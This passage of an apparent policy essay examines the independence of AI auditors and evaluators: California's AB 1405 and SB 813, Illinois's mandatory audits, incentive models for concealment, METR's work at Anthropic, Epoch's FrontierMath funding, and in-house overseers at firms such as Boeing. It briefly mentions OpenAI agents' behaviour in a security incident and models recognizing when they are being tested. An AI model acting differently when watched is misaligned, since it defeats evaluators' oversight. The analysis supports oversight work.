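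The agency estimated that running the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), though an earlier Assembly estimate treated the same range as a start-up cost. If 500 auditors registered and fees had to cover $5 million, each would owe $10,000 a year. That fee would be a hardship for a two-person specialist firm, though not for a large accounting firm.

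### How accountants kept their own rules

AB 1405 had no formal opponents at its first hearing in April 2025, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405*. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, submitted only a letter of concern. Brown testified in favor, his firm BABL AI reported. A registry would give specialist firms like his an official status they lacked.

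By that summer there were two sets of critics with different complaints. The business lobby, which included the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations, thought the idea was premature. The California Senate Governmental Organization Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) summarizes the lobby's argument that the field had no comprehensive standards and too few qualified people, so compulsory audits would be costly and inconsistent. The coalition wanted companies to try voluntary audits or self-assessments first. By August the Business Software Alliance had moved from concern to opposition, as it told senators in its *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

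The lobby's description of the field was largely accurate. But the bill did not require any company to buy an audit. The coalition also complained that the bill lacked meaningful professional requirements for auditors, which a stricter registry would have addressed better than no registry.

The Board of Accountancy, the state body that licenses accountants, warned of "inconsistencies in who can perform the audits" and of overlapping responsibility for overseeing the auditors, in a statement quoted by the California Senate Appropriations Committee. An accountant who audited AI would have answered to two regulators, only one of which was run by people who knew accountancy.

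In *California Counts on California CPAs* (2026), a packet for members lobbying legislators, the accountants' professional society CalCPA describes the profession's rules as a "plug-and-play framework" for new subjects such as AI. It urges lawmakers to build on those rules and to avoid relying on providers without comparable independence, standards or oversight. Colonel Carter made much the same argument to the Senate in 1933.

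CalCPA had a point, because its members have passed an exam and can lose their license, while a specialist AI auditor may have neither credential and can lose only a place on a list. But these safeguards concern an auditor's conduct and general training, so they are weak evidence that an accountant could recognize a dangerous model.

The bill stalled in the Senate in August 2025. On August 25, 2026, senators rewrote much of it, and both houses passed the new version five days later. The changes gave accountants most of what they needed. Licensed accountants still have to register, but they count as meeting the state's independence rules if they follow California's accountancy law, the AICPA's code of conduct and its standards for this kind of engagement. Following them also satisfies the rules on what the report must contain, provided it covers the right subjects. If the agency finds that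 an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures and reports back.

The agency may adopt further standards on independence and competence. Other registered auditors would have to follow them, but the exemption for accountants covers these standards too. If the agency later restored the 12-month ban on joining a client, the ban would apparently bind BABL AI but not an accounting firm that complied with its own code.

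The exemption doesn't necessarily hold accountants to a lower standard, because the AICPA's code is long and in places stricter than AB 1405. But it lets an association of accountants, rather than the state, decide much of what independence requires of accountants who audit AI. In Abbott's terms, accountants failed to win exclusive control of the work, since technical firms can register too, but they kept control over their own members. As a result, accountants and technical firms can now sell the same audit under different rules.

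Other supporters included Anthropic, which develops frontier models and could itself be audited, and A-LIGN, which sells compliance audits. Frontier developers and the wider software industry took different sides. Large developers already employ compliance staff and publish safety reports, so an audit costs them relatively little.

### Independent verification organizations

California's second law, SB 813 by Senator Jerry McNerney, comes closer to testing competence. It creates the status of independent verification organization (IVO) for AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing how to measure them. The text, posted on the legislation-tracking service GovBuddy as *SB 813* (2026), gives the same Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the application process, the criteria and the procedure for suspending an IVO.

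Under SB 813, an applicant to become an independent verification organization (IVO) must submit its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, and documents that let the agency verify them. This gives a public body a reason to check what auditors say about themselves, while under AB 1405 auditors are only asked to provide the description. The agency must consider whether the applicant's staff have enough technical expertise. Its procedure for suspending an IVO must take account of conflicts of interest, misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity, among other things. Universities and nonprofits can apply as well as companies.

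An IVO must operate and be managed independently of the company it assesses, and must reach its conclusions free of that company's control. The company can pay it reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a good report, but it doesn't stop the company from hiring a different IVO next year. IVOs must also report annually to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on funding changes that bear on their independence, which would let outsiders notice if an IVO came to rely on a single developer.

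SB 813 does not require any company to use an IVO or get an audit, and an IVO's approval is not a state endorsement. An earlier version offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits, which would have given them a strong reason to apply, but the legislature removed that protection.

The final law also omits a seven-member state commission that the bill still proposed in June 2026. The commission would have written minimum standards for compliance and more demanding ones for safety. The president of the Board of Accountancy, or a deputy, would have had a seat, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final law, working groups instead advise the agency on standards and criteria. They must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Engineers know the systems best, but including them gives companies that IVOs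 will assess a say in how the state chooses IVOs.

### Illinois, Virginia and Congress

Unlike California, Illinois made audits compulsory. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, passed the state senate by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0 in May 2026. According to *IL SB0315* (2026), a summary and voting record from the tracking service LegiScan, large frontier developers must get an independent third-party audit every year. The Act takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start in 2028. It sets rules on the auditor's access, record keeping and publishing results, but exempts some information from public-records requests.

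The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security runs the reporting system and issues guidance, in consultation with the attorney general. Developers that break the law face civil penalties, but members of the public cannot sue under it. LegiScan's summary mentions no license or register for auditors. Since developers must get the audit, they will presumably hire and pay the auditors themselves.

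Accountants got both a regulated title and guaranteed work in 1933, but the American states have therefore split the two for AI auditors. California decides who may call themselves a registered AI auditor but does not require anyone to hire one. Illinois requires a handful of very large companies to hire auditors, starting a year before California's registry has to open. That registry will not cover the Illinois audits, because it applies only to compliance with California law. The same few evaluators may end up doing both kinds of audit, and the first Illinois audits could set the pattern for what a frontier audit contains because nobody has done a compulsory one before.

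Virginia's HB 797, from the 2026 session, provides for a study of licensing AI auditors but does not create a license. Licensing would add the proof of competence that California's registry lacks, but Virginia would first have to decide what a competent AI auditor needs to know. The ACM's objection to licensing software engineers applies here too, because a license suggests to the public that this standard has already been settled.

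Congress has passed no law on AI auditors. The VET AI Act, which Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito introduced in 2024, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidelines for outside assurance. It would also have an advisory committee recommend qualifications for the people who provide that assurance. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy run a compulsory evaluation program for the most advanced models. Such public control of testing is close to the idea Carter talked the Senate out of.

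In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published a framework that would require developers of advanced AI to engage a qualified independent evaluator with no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review of it. According to the framework, as quoted by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, evaluators would have to protect confidential information but would otherwise be largely free to publish their concerns, including about the developer's conduct during the review. The framework calls for more openness than AB 1405 requires, but the developer would still pick the evaluator.

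*The Next Web* reported in October 2026 that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress would not require evaluators to have a license. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic called the wording of that clause imprecise and promised to rewrite it. If Congress adopted a broad version of the clause, California's registry might never open.

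## What independence means when the audited firm pays

New York City, California and the European Union all let a company hire and pay its own auditor, yet expect that auditor to be independent. Accountants have worked under this arrangement for more than a century, and their international code of ethics divides independence into two parts. Auditors have independence of mind if they reach their conclusions free of influences that would compromise their judgment. They have independence in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the relevant facts would believe they had independence of mind.

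An auditor can be independent without appearing so, and the reverse is also possible. Someone whose brother runs the client's AI team might write an honest report that few people would trust. An auditor with no ties to the client might soften a report out of timidity, and nobody would know. Because outsiders can't observe an auditor's state of mind, most rules deal with visible facts such as shares, past jobs and family ties.

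The code lists five threats to independence:

- Self-interest: the auditor gains from a particular result, as when one developer provides half of an evaluator's income.
- Self-review: the auditor checks their own earlier work, such as an approval process that they designed for a bank.
- Advocacy: the auditor has taken the client's side in public, perhaps by testifying for a bill the client wanted.
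- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic.
- Intimidation: the client threatens, openly or not, to replace the auditor, sue, or cut off access.

Under the code, a fee that the client negotiates and pays always creates a self-interest threat and may create an intimidation threat. Accountants look for safeguards that reduce the threat to an acceptable level, such as a review by a colleague outside the team, and decline the work only if no safeguard would be enough. In 1978 a commission set up by the American accountants' institute called complete independence a practical impossibility, because the client hires and pays the auditor.

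### Six kinds of dependence

Payment is only one of the ways in which a company can influence the people who check it. Six questions separate them:

- Who selects the overseer?
- Who pays?
- Who grants access to systems, records and staff?
- Who sets the scope of the work?
- Who can edit the report or block its publication?
- Where does the overseer hope to work next?

The ProPublica reporters who examined COMPAS did not depend on its maker in any of these ways. They picked the subject, their newsroom paid them, they got the scores through a public-records request, and the company had no say over publication. An auditor under an ordinary private contract may depend on the client in all six.

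Many arrangements are mixed. A government could appoint and pay an evaluator who still had to ask the developer for access to an unreleased model. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that how much an evaluator can see shapes the whole method. An evaluator who can only type prompts into a model has to judge it by its answers, while one who can also read its written reasoning may notice that the model recognized it was being tested.

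The scope of an audit can matter just as much. The retailer with the résumé screener could allow tests that swap men's and women's names but exclude tests of career breaks. The auditor would then write a truthful report that missed the main problem.

### When concealing a bad finding pays

Financial dependence is the easiest kind to analyze. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued that an auditor's other clients help keep it honest. A new client is expensive to audit in the first year because the auditor has to learn how the company works. After that, the auditor can audit it more cheaply than a newcomer could, so the client becomes a source of future profit and gains leverage over the auditor. The other clients counter that leverage because they may leave if they learn that the auditor covered something up.

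Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault and must decide whether to report it. Let q be the chance that an honest report loses the client, and F the future profit from that client. Honesty then costs the auditor q × F on average. If the auditor conceals the fault, the client stays, but there is a chance p that somebody discovers the concealment. Discovery costs the auditor R, the profit from other clients who then leave, plus L, any damages and penalties. The average cost of concealment is p × (R + L), so concealment pays when

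q × F > p × (R + L)

Suppose the auditor thinks honesty carries an even chance of losing a client worth $4 million in future profit, so honesty costs $2 million on average. Concealment has a 5% chance of being discovered, which would lose the auditor its other clients, worth $20 million. If nobody can sue, concealment costs only $1 million on average. Honesty would be cheaper if the chance of discovery rose above 10%, if the other clients were worth more than $40 million, or if the auditor faced damages of more than $20 million.

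These sums are for an auditor who cares only about money and keeps the client even if the concealment is discovered. If the auditor lost that client too, concealment would cost $1.2 million, still less than $2 million.

DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms are more trustworthy because they have more clients to lose. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, is a counterexample. It earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, less than 1% of its worldwide revenue, yet it approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and it collapsed in 2002. The firm had far more to lose than to gain, but the career of the partner in charge of the audit rested largely on Enron, so he had much less to lose, relative to what he could gain, than his firm did.

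Frontier evaluators are in a worse position than large accounting firms because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose every client is worth $4 million in future profit and the chance of discovery is 5%. An accounting firm with 200 clients has $796 million at stake with its other clients, so concealment costs it nearly $40 million on average. An evaluator with five clients has $16 million at stake with the others, so concealment costs it $0.8 million on average. With two clients, that cost falls to $0.2 million. Scarcity also makes each client worth more to the evaluator, since a lost client is hard to replace.

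DeAngelo's argument also depends on clients leaving a discredited auditor. A listed company has a reason to leave, since its investors would stop trusting accounts signed by that auditor. An employer that buys a bias audit only to satisfy New York City's rule may not care, and some developers might prefer an auditor known to be lenient.

A misleading report may also be less likely to be discovered in AI than in accounting. Hidden debts tend to surface when a company runs out of money. If an evaluator plays down a model's ability to help make a pathogen, and nobody misuses the model, there may never be an event that exposes the report.

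### Bias without intent

In DeAngelo's account, the auditor knows the truth and chooses whether to hide it. Max Bazerman, Don Moore and several colleagues, who study judgment and decision-making, think most bad audits don't happen this way. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Moore argued that people with a reason to prefer one conclusion tend to end up believing it, because they look harder for flaws in evidence against it. An auditor can therefore mislead the public without intending to.

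In one experiment, participants read identical information about a fictional company that was for sale. Some played the seller's auditor and others the buyer's. The researchers asked for private estimates of the company's true value and offered rewards for accuracy. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates 30% higher on average than the buyers' auditors did. In another experiment, 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Those who imagined the company had hired them were on average 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for a different company.

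If this is right, raising the penalties or the chance of discovery will deter deliberate cover-ups but not biases that auditors don't notice in themselves. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore instead proposed removing the reasons for bias, through fixed contracts during which a client could not dismiss its auditor and a ban on auditors taking jobs with clients.

Defenders of the profession replied that laboratory studies leave out much of what keeps real auditors honest, such as colleagues who review their work. Some evidence supports this. In a 2002 experiment, Ronald King found that self-serving bias disappeared when the people playing auditors belonged to a group that pressed its members to follow shared norms. The same year, Mark DeFond and colleagues studied actual audits of companies in financial trouble and found that auditors who earned more from selling a client other services were no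 less likely to warn that the client might not survive.

DeFond's study is weaker support than it appears, because it compares larger and smaller client fees but includes no auditors paid by anyone else. King's result is more encouraging, but it depends on a group with clear norms, and AI auditors have few shared standards.

The scope for bias also depends on how much judgment an audit requires. Two auditors who divide a selection rate of 25.5% by one of 30% will get the same ratio whoever pays them. It takes much more judgment to decide whether a developer's evidence shows that the risk of catastrophe is low, so an evaluator friendly to the developer could judge it far too favorably without noticing.

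The auditors in the second experiment received nothing from the companies they imagined working for. If imagining a client is enough to bias an expert's judgment, evaluators who refuse payment may also be biased.

### Evaluators who take no payment

METR has gone further than most evaluators in refusing developers' money. It relies mainly on donations and turns down any made or directed by employees of frontier developers. But it accepts "significant free tokens", its term for free use of the developers' models, which it would otherwise have to buy.

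In August 2026 the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of a July security incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) states that the two nonprofits took no payment from OpenAI. However, they had free credits and spent six days on site, and OpenAI could redact the report.

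The agreement with OpenAI limited the work to how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from the single week it had defined as in scope, although it had publicly described related events from before and after that week. OpenAI also wrote its own report, partly based on the investigators' work, and the investigators did not see that report before it was published.

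A small team with six days on site could not have examined everything, but the excluded subjects were the ones on which OpenAI was most open to criticism. Greenblatt lists the exclusions plainly, so a careful reader can see that the investigation did not endorse OpenAI's account, but someone who hears only that two independent groups investigated the incident could easily assume that it did.

METR has been unusually frank about its need for companies' goodwill. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models and confidential information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. None of them could veto the final report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the release of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part, disliked the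 findings and left.

Companies could also redact their own information. METR mentioned a redaction only where it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions, and set a fairly high bar for contesting one. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment.

An editor might cut such a claim for reasons unrelated to pleasing anyone. METR stands by its conclusions but says the need for strong working relationships affected both the design of the exercise and these smaller decisions. In DeAngelo's terms, F can be future access as well as future profit.

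### METR's criticism of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic later in 2026 is the best evidence so far that an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still criticize it. Anthropic invited METR in and gave its staff access to internal data for about 11 weeks (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). The assessment included about 15 staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but again used free tokens.

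In November METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani report that METR also criticized the public version of Anthropic's August risk report for understating this acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings appeared in the month Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public.

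METR had criticized the company before. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR deeper access in the autumn. The chance that an honest report would end the relationship, q in the inequality, was evidently below one. This is weak evidence about other developers, though, because Anthropic was promoting outside evaluation at the time, and dropping its best-known evaluator for being critical would have looked bad.

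Anthropic had written in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirements, apart from the tokens. It is harder to see how it meets the operational one, since six of its staff worked in Anthropic's offices on equipment that Anthropic supplied, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

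Anthropic also kept the right to redact any information that was not already public, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right, and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. As a result, outsiders can't check METR's main conclusions, which it published freely.

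An earlier review shows that a company's formal rights over what reviewers publish don't reliably predict how it will use them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it, but Anthropic redacted nothing. However, they had worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they probably had fewer secrets to reveal. If so, evaluators who gain deeper access may have to publish less of what they learn.

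METR has a method for judging redactions. In a March 2026 review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) considered how much the company had removed, whether its reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing material mattered to the conclusions. This method gives evaluators a recognized way to object, much as the 1933 letter from the accounting firms did for auditors, but readers must still trust the evaluator's judgment.

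In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that trust in auditors is a poor basis for safety standards. She thinks the science of loss-of-control risk is too immature for auditors simply to verify companies' claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. A financial auditor can keep a client's ledger confidential because investors broadly know what the audit involved. Readers of a frontier evaluation often lack that knowledge, so redactions do more damage.

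Anthropic also influenced the scope. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The decision may have had an innocent explanation, but the check would have been useful because Anthropic's chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow its work on capabilities.

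One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review the person's work. California's AB 1405 is stricter and bans such talks during a covered audit. METR tries to make developers' offers less tempting by paying base salaries that its *Careers* page describes as "competitive with top AI labs". But a nonprofit can't match the shares that a developer offers, especially when the developer is about to go public.

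### Epoch AI's undisclosed funder

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly secret mathematics problems for testing AI models. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch revealed around the same time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, explained in January 2025 that its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He said Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open from the start, especially with the mathematicians who wrote the problems, some of whom had not known who was paying.

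Access was also an issue, but the reverse of METR's, because OpenAI, the company being tested, had most of the problems and their solutions. It had agreed orally not to train on them, and Epoch was holding back a separate set that OpenAI had not seen. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise. But readers of the original November paper had no reason to ask about OpenAI's access, because OpenAI could keep its role as funder secret.

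The late disclosure damaged independence in appearance, though it did not make any of the problems easier or any score wrong. The damage was harmful because the main appeal of a secret benchmark is that people can trust the result without seeing the questions.

### Proposed safeguards

Two sets of proposals try to fix these problems while still letting the developer choose its auditor. The first, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), sets out how private auditors should check frontier developers. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that do such work or might want to, so they know the problems well but have a stake in the market. The second is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, to which METR contributed. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls it the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation.

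Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to avoid depending heavily on any one client. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues set no figure for AI, because a firm that audits only frontier developers would struggle to stay within either limit. It would need at least seven clients of equal size to meet the 15% limit and ten to meet the 10% limit. A large accounting firm could easily meet such a limit, but a specialist evaluator would have to find other customers. The limit might therefore shift work from the people who best understand the models to accountants.

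Limiting the share of revenue a firm gets from one client would not always make honesty the more profitable choice. The auditor in the earlier example sees a 50% chance of losing the client by being honest and a 5% chance of discovery after concealment. Without the risk of damages, honesty costs less than concealment only if the other clients are together worth more than ten times as much as this one. If profits are proportional to fees, this client must then account for less than about 9% of the firm's revenue, so limits of 10% and 15% would both be too loose.

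Both sets of proposals, like California's SB 813, forbid pay that depends on the audit's result. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this is not enough, because an auditor may still hope for future work. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the developer and require everyone else on the audit to disclose any they hold. A complete ban might leave too few qualified people, because many experts have worked for frontier developers and been paid partly in shares.

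Cooling-off periods raise the same difficulty. Brundage and colleagues want them for people who move in either direction between developers and auditors. If a long period would exclude too many experts, they would let recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor. They recognize that the lead auditor could become a front for a subcontractor who did all the work, so they suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

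AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and Brundage and colleagues want public registers of such ties. Disclosure would have helped readers of Epoch's first paper, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate because they had given a warning. A professional evaluator with a reputation to protect might behave better, but the experiment is a good reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

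Other safeguards cover how the audit is done and reported. The proposals would let auditors choose their own methods and measures instead of only checking the ones the company prefers. Brundage and colleagues would also let them widen the scope if they found something unexpected. Standard contract terms would set a minimum level of access and reporting, making it harder for companies to shop around for a compliant auditor. The company could correct factual errors and record its objections. Its board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report even if the public saw only a redacted version.

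The table matches each safeguard to the six questions. A dash marks a question that it leaves unanswered.

| Safeguard | Who selects | Who pays | Access | Scope | Editing | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on revenue from one client | – | Partly | – | – | – | – |
| Pay that doesn't depend on the result | – | Partly | – | – | – | – |
| Cooling-off periods | – | – | – | – | – | Partly |
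| Disclosure of conflicts | – | Partly | – | – | – | Partly |
| Auditor's freedom over method and scope | – | – | – | Mostly | – | – |
| Standard contract terms | Partly | – | Partly | – | Partly | – |
| Full report to the board or a regulator | – | – | – | – | Partly | – |

None of these safeguards changes who chooses the auditor. Standard terms make auditors more alike, but a developer can still choose the one it expects to be most lenient. Brundage and colleagues think it would be better to move away from direct payment by the audited company before the industry grows much larger, and they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Illinois has since made frontier audits mandatory, apparently without an alternative to direct payment.

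Access would remain a problem even if someone other than the developer paid the auditor. Brundage and colleagues rank audits on a four-level scale by how little the auditor has to take on trust, and they place the best current practice at the lowest level. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody yet knows how to do such an audit. Until someone does, even an auditor that a government selects and pays will have to accept some of what the developer says about its own systems.

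## Overseers employed by the firm they check

Cooling-off periods and limits on client revenue do little to protect the independence of an overseer on the company's payroll, who has only one client. Governance officers, internal auditors and staff red-teamers depend on their employer in all six ways that an outside auditor may depend on a client. They can't be independent in the way an outsider can, but some arrangements make it easier for them to deliver bad news.

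A reporting line to the board lets overseers bypass an executive whose product they have criticized. Protection from dismissal makes that less risky. Control over their own findings means a manager can disagree with a report but not rewrite it. Being able to take a finding to a regulator or another outsider matters when everyone inside the company wants to suppress it.

Internal auditors have the best-established access to the board. Under their profession's international standards, the board approves the appointment and removal of the head of internal audit. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, who held that job at the telecoms company WorldCom, was looking into misclassified costs when the chief financial officer asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the chair of the board's audit committee instead, and the company soon admitted to misreporting $3.8 billion of expenses. But directors act for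 shareholders, who lose money when a company falsifies its accounts. Directors may be less receptive to a warning about a profitable AI model that mainly endangers other people.

### What responsible-AI staff can stop

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on in-house work, reviewing 161 studies of industry practitioners published up to August 2025. Since about 2023, companies have created more dedicated responsible AI posts and made tasks such as fairness testing more routine. But more than 120 of the studies mention that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. Leaders often resisted it when it would cost money or delay a launch, and specialist posts were often insecure. Staff at startups had even less support.

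Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants. They are a good way to learn how staff experience launch decisions, but they do not reliably show how often an objection succeeds. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft employs many of the people this literature describes.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) examines how much influence AI ethics workers have over products, based on interviews with 26 of them at eight US technology companies between February and July 2023. Eighteen worked at companies with at least 80,000 employees. The interviewees lacked authority over products, so they had to persuade the product teams, often by presenting ethics as legal compliance or product quality. That approach works badly for risks that are legal and that customers wouldn't notice.

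Product managers often have more say over a launch. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) combined 25 interviews with a survey of more than 300 people in product management. Some responsible practices were up to 14 times more likely at companies with committed leaders and clear principles. This doesn't prove that leadership caused the difference, but if it did, in-house oversight will be weakest at the companies that most need it. Red-teamers have similar trouble. The 17 people from companies and universities interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) described resistance and inertia within their organizations.

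A record of actual decisions would be a better measure. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask developers to name the person who can stop a training run or a release, and to disclose whether anyone has ever used or tested that power. They consider a power that nobody has used or tested to be only a claim. They also want developers to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge. A company could inflate that number with trivial changes, but it would still be more informative than an organization chart.

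The best-known disputes ended with the overseer leaving. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google staff from it. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later Google fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

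These cases made the news because they went badly, and overseers who quietly win an argument get no coverage. More recent evidence is mixed. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's stress tests of alignment, said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but he stayed at the company. His chief executive was also calling for slower progress, however, so Hubinger's experience is a poor guide to what would happen to someone who tried to block a launch that management wanted.

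### Europe's data protection officers

Article 38 of the GDPR bars employers from telling data protection officers how to do their tasks, and from dismissing or otherwise penalizing them for doing those tasks. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and is also the regulator's contact at the company.

It is hard to prove why an officer lost the job. In 2018 the German manufacturer Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer and cited a reorganization. German law is stricter than the GDPR. It requires a serious reason for dismissing an officer, even when the dismissal is unrelated to the officer's duties, and the protection lasts for a year after the appointment ends. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice accepted this rule, provided that companies could still remove officers who were unqualified or neglected their duties. Germany's Federal Labor Court then ruled the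 dismissal invalid. Under the GDPR alone, the officer would have had to argue that the reorganization was a pretext.

Courts and regulators have also restricted which other jobs an officer can hold. In a 2023 case about the chipmaker X-FAB, the Court of Justice ruled that an officer can't hold another role that involves deciding why and how the company uses personal data. Belgium's regulator had fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 in 2020 because its officer also ran compliance, risk management and audit. In 2022 Berlin's regulator fined a retail group's subsidiary €525,000 because its officer managed two companies that processed data for it.

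These rulings create a problem for the many data protection officers who have taken on AI governance. If the AI role includes deciding which personal data a model will use, it may disqualify them from the protected post. If they only advise, they keep the protection, but only for data protection tasks. An officer is protected when objecting that a chatbot leaks customers' addresses, but probably not when objecting that it gives dangerous chemistry advice. The EU AI Act creates no equivalent post for AI oversight.

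In 2023, 25 European data protection authorities investigated how data protection officers worked in practice and received more than 17,000 responses. They found that some officers had too few resources, conflicting duties or no direct line to top management. Companies do not always honor the legal guarantees, and even an officer who has every protection can only advise.

### Boeing's delegated employees

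Some Boeing employees have the power that data protection officers lack. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft makers, doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new design, so it lets selected company employees check some parts on its behalf. A Boeing engineer might compare part of a flight-control system with the regulations and sign that it complies, and the signature counts as the FAA's. When investigators examined the 737 MAX, around 1,500 Boeing employees had this authority, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

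Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft includes an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the delegated employees who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

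Open pressure explains only part of what the committee found. In 2013 Boeing staff discussed treating MCAS as an extension of an older system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A delegated employee agreed. Nobody needed to threaten him. As Bazerman and his colleagues would expect, someone who shares a schedule and a career ladder with a project team can easily come to see its problems the way the team does.

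Congress responded in December 2020 by banning interference with delegated employees. Two months later, the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that Boeing's structure still did not ensure that these employees were adequately independent. In February 2024, an expert panel found that a reorganization had made retaliation harder but that it was still possible, particularly through salaries and layoff rankings. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing. The agency alleged, among other things, that an employee had pressed a delegated colleague to approve a 737 MAX that the colleague had found did not comply, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule.

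Boeing's experience suggests that a formal power to refuse may not be enough for AI overseers. The delegated employees had written standards, a signature that the company needed and a regulator behind them, but Boeing still set their pay. The safeguards did have some value. The colleague in the 2025 case identified the problem, and the FAA could punish the company for the pressure. It could also take back delegated work, as it did in 2019 when it began issuing the airworthiness certificate for each new MAX itself. A government that let a developer's own evaluators approve AI models would need an agency with comparable standards and powers, and no American state has one.

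### What staff may tell outsiders

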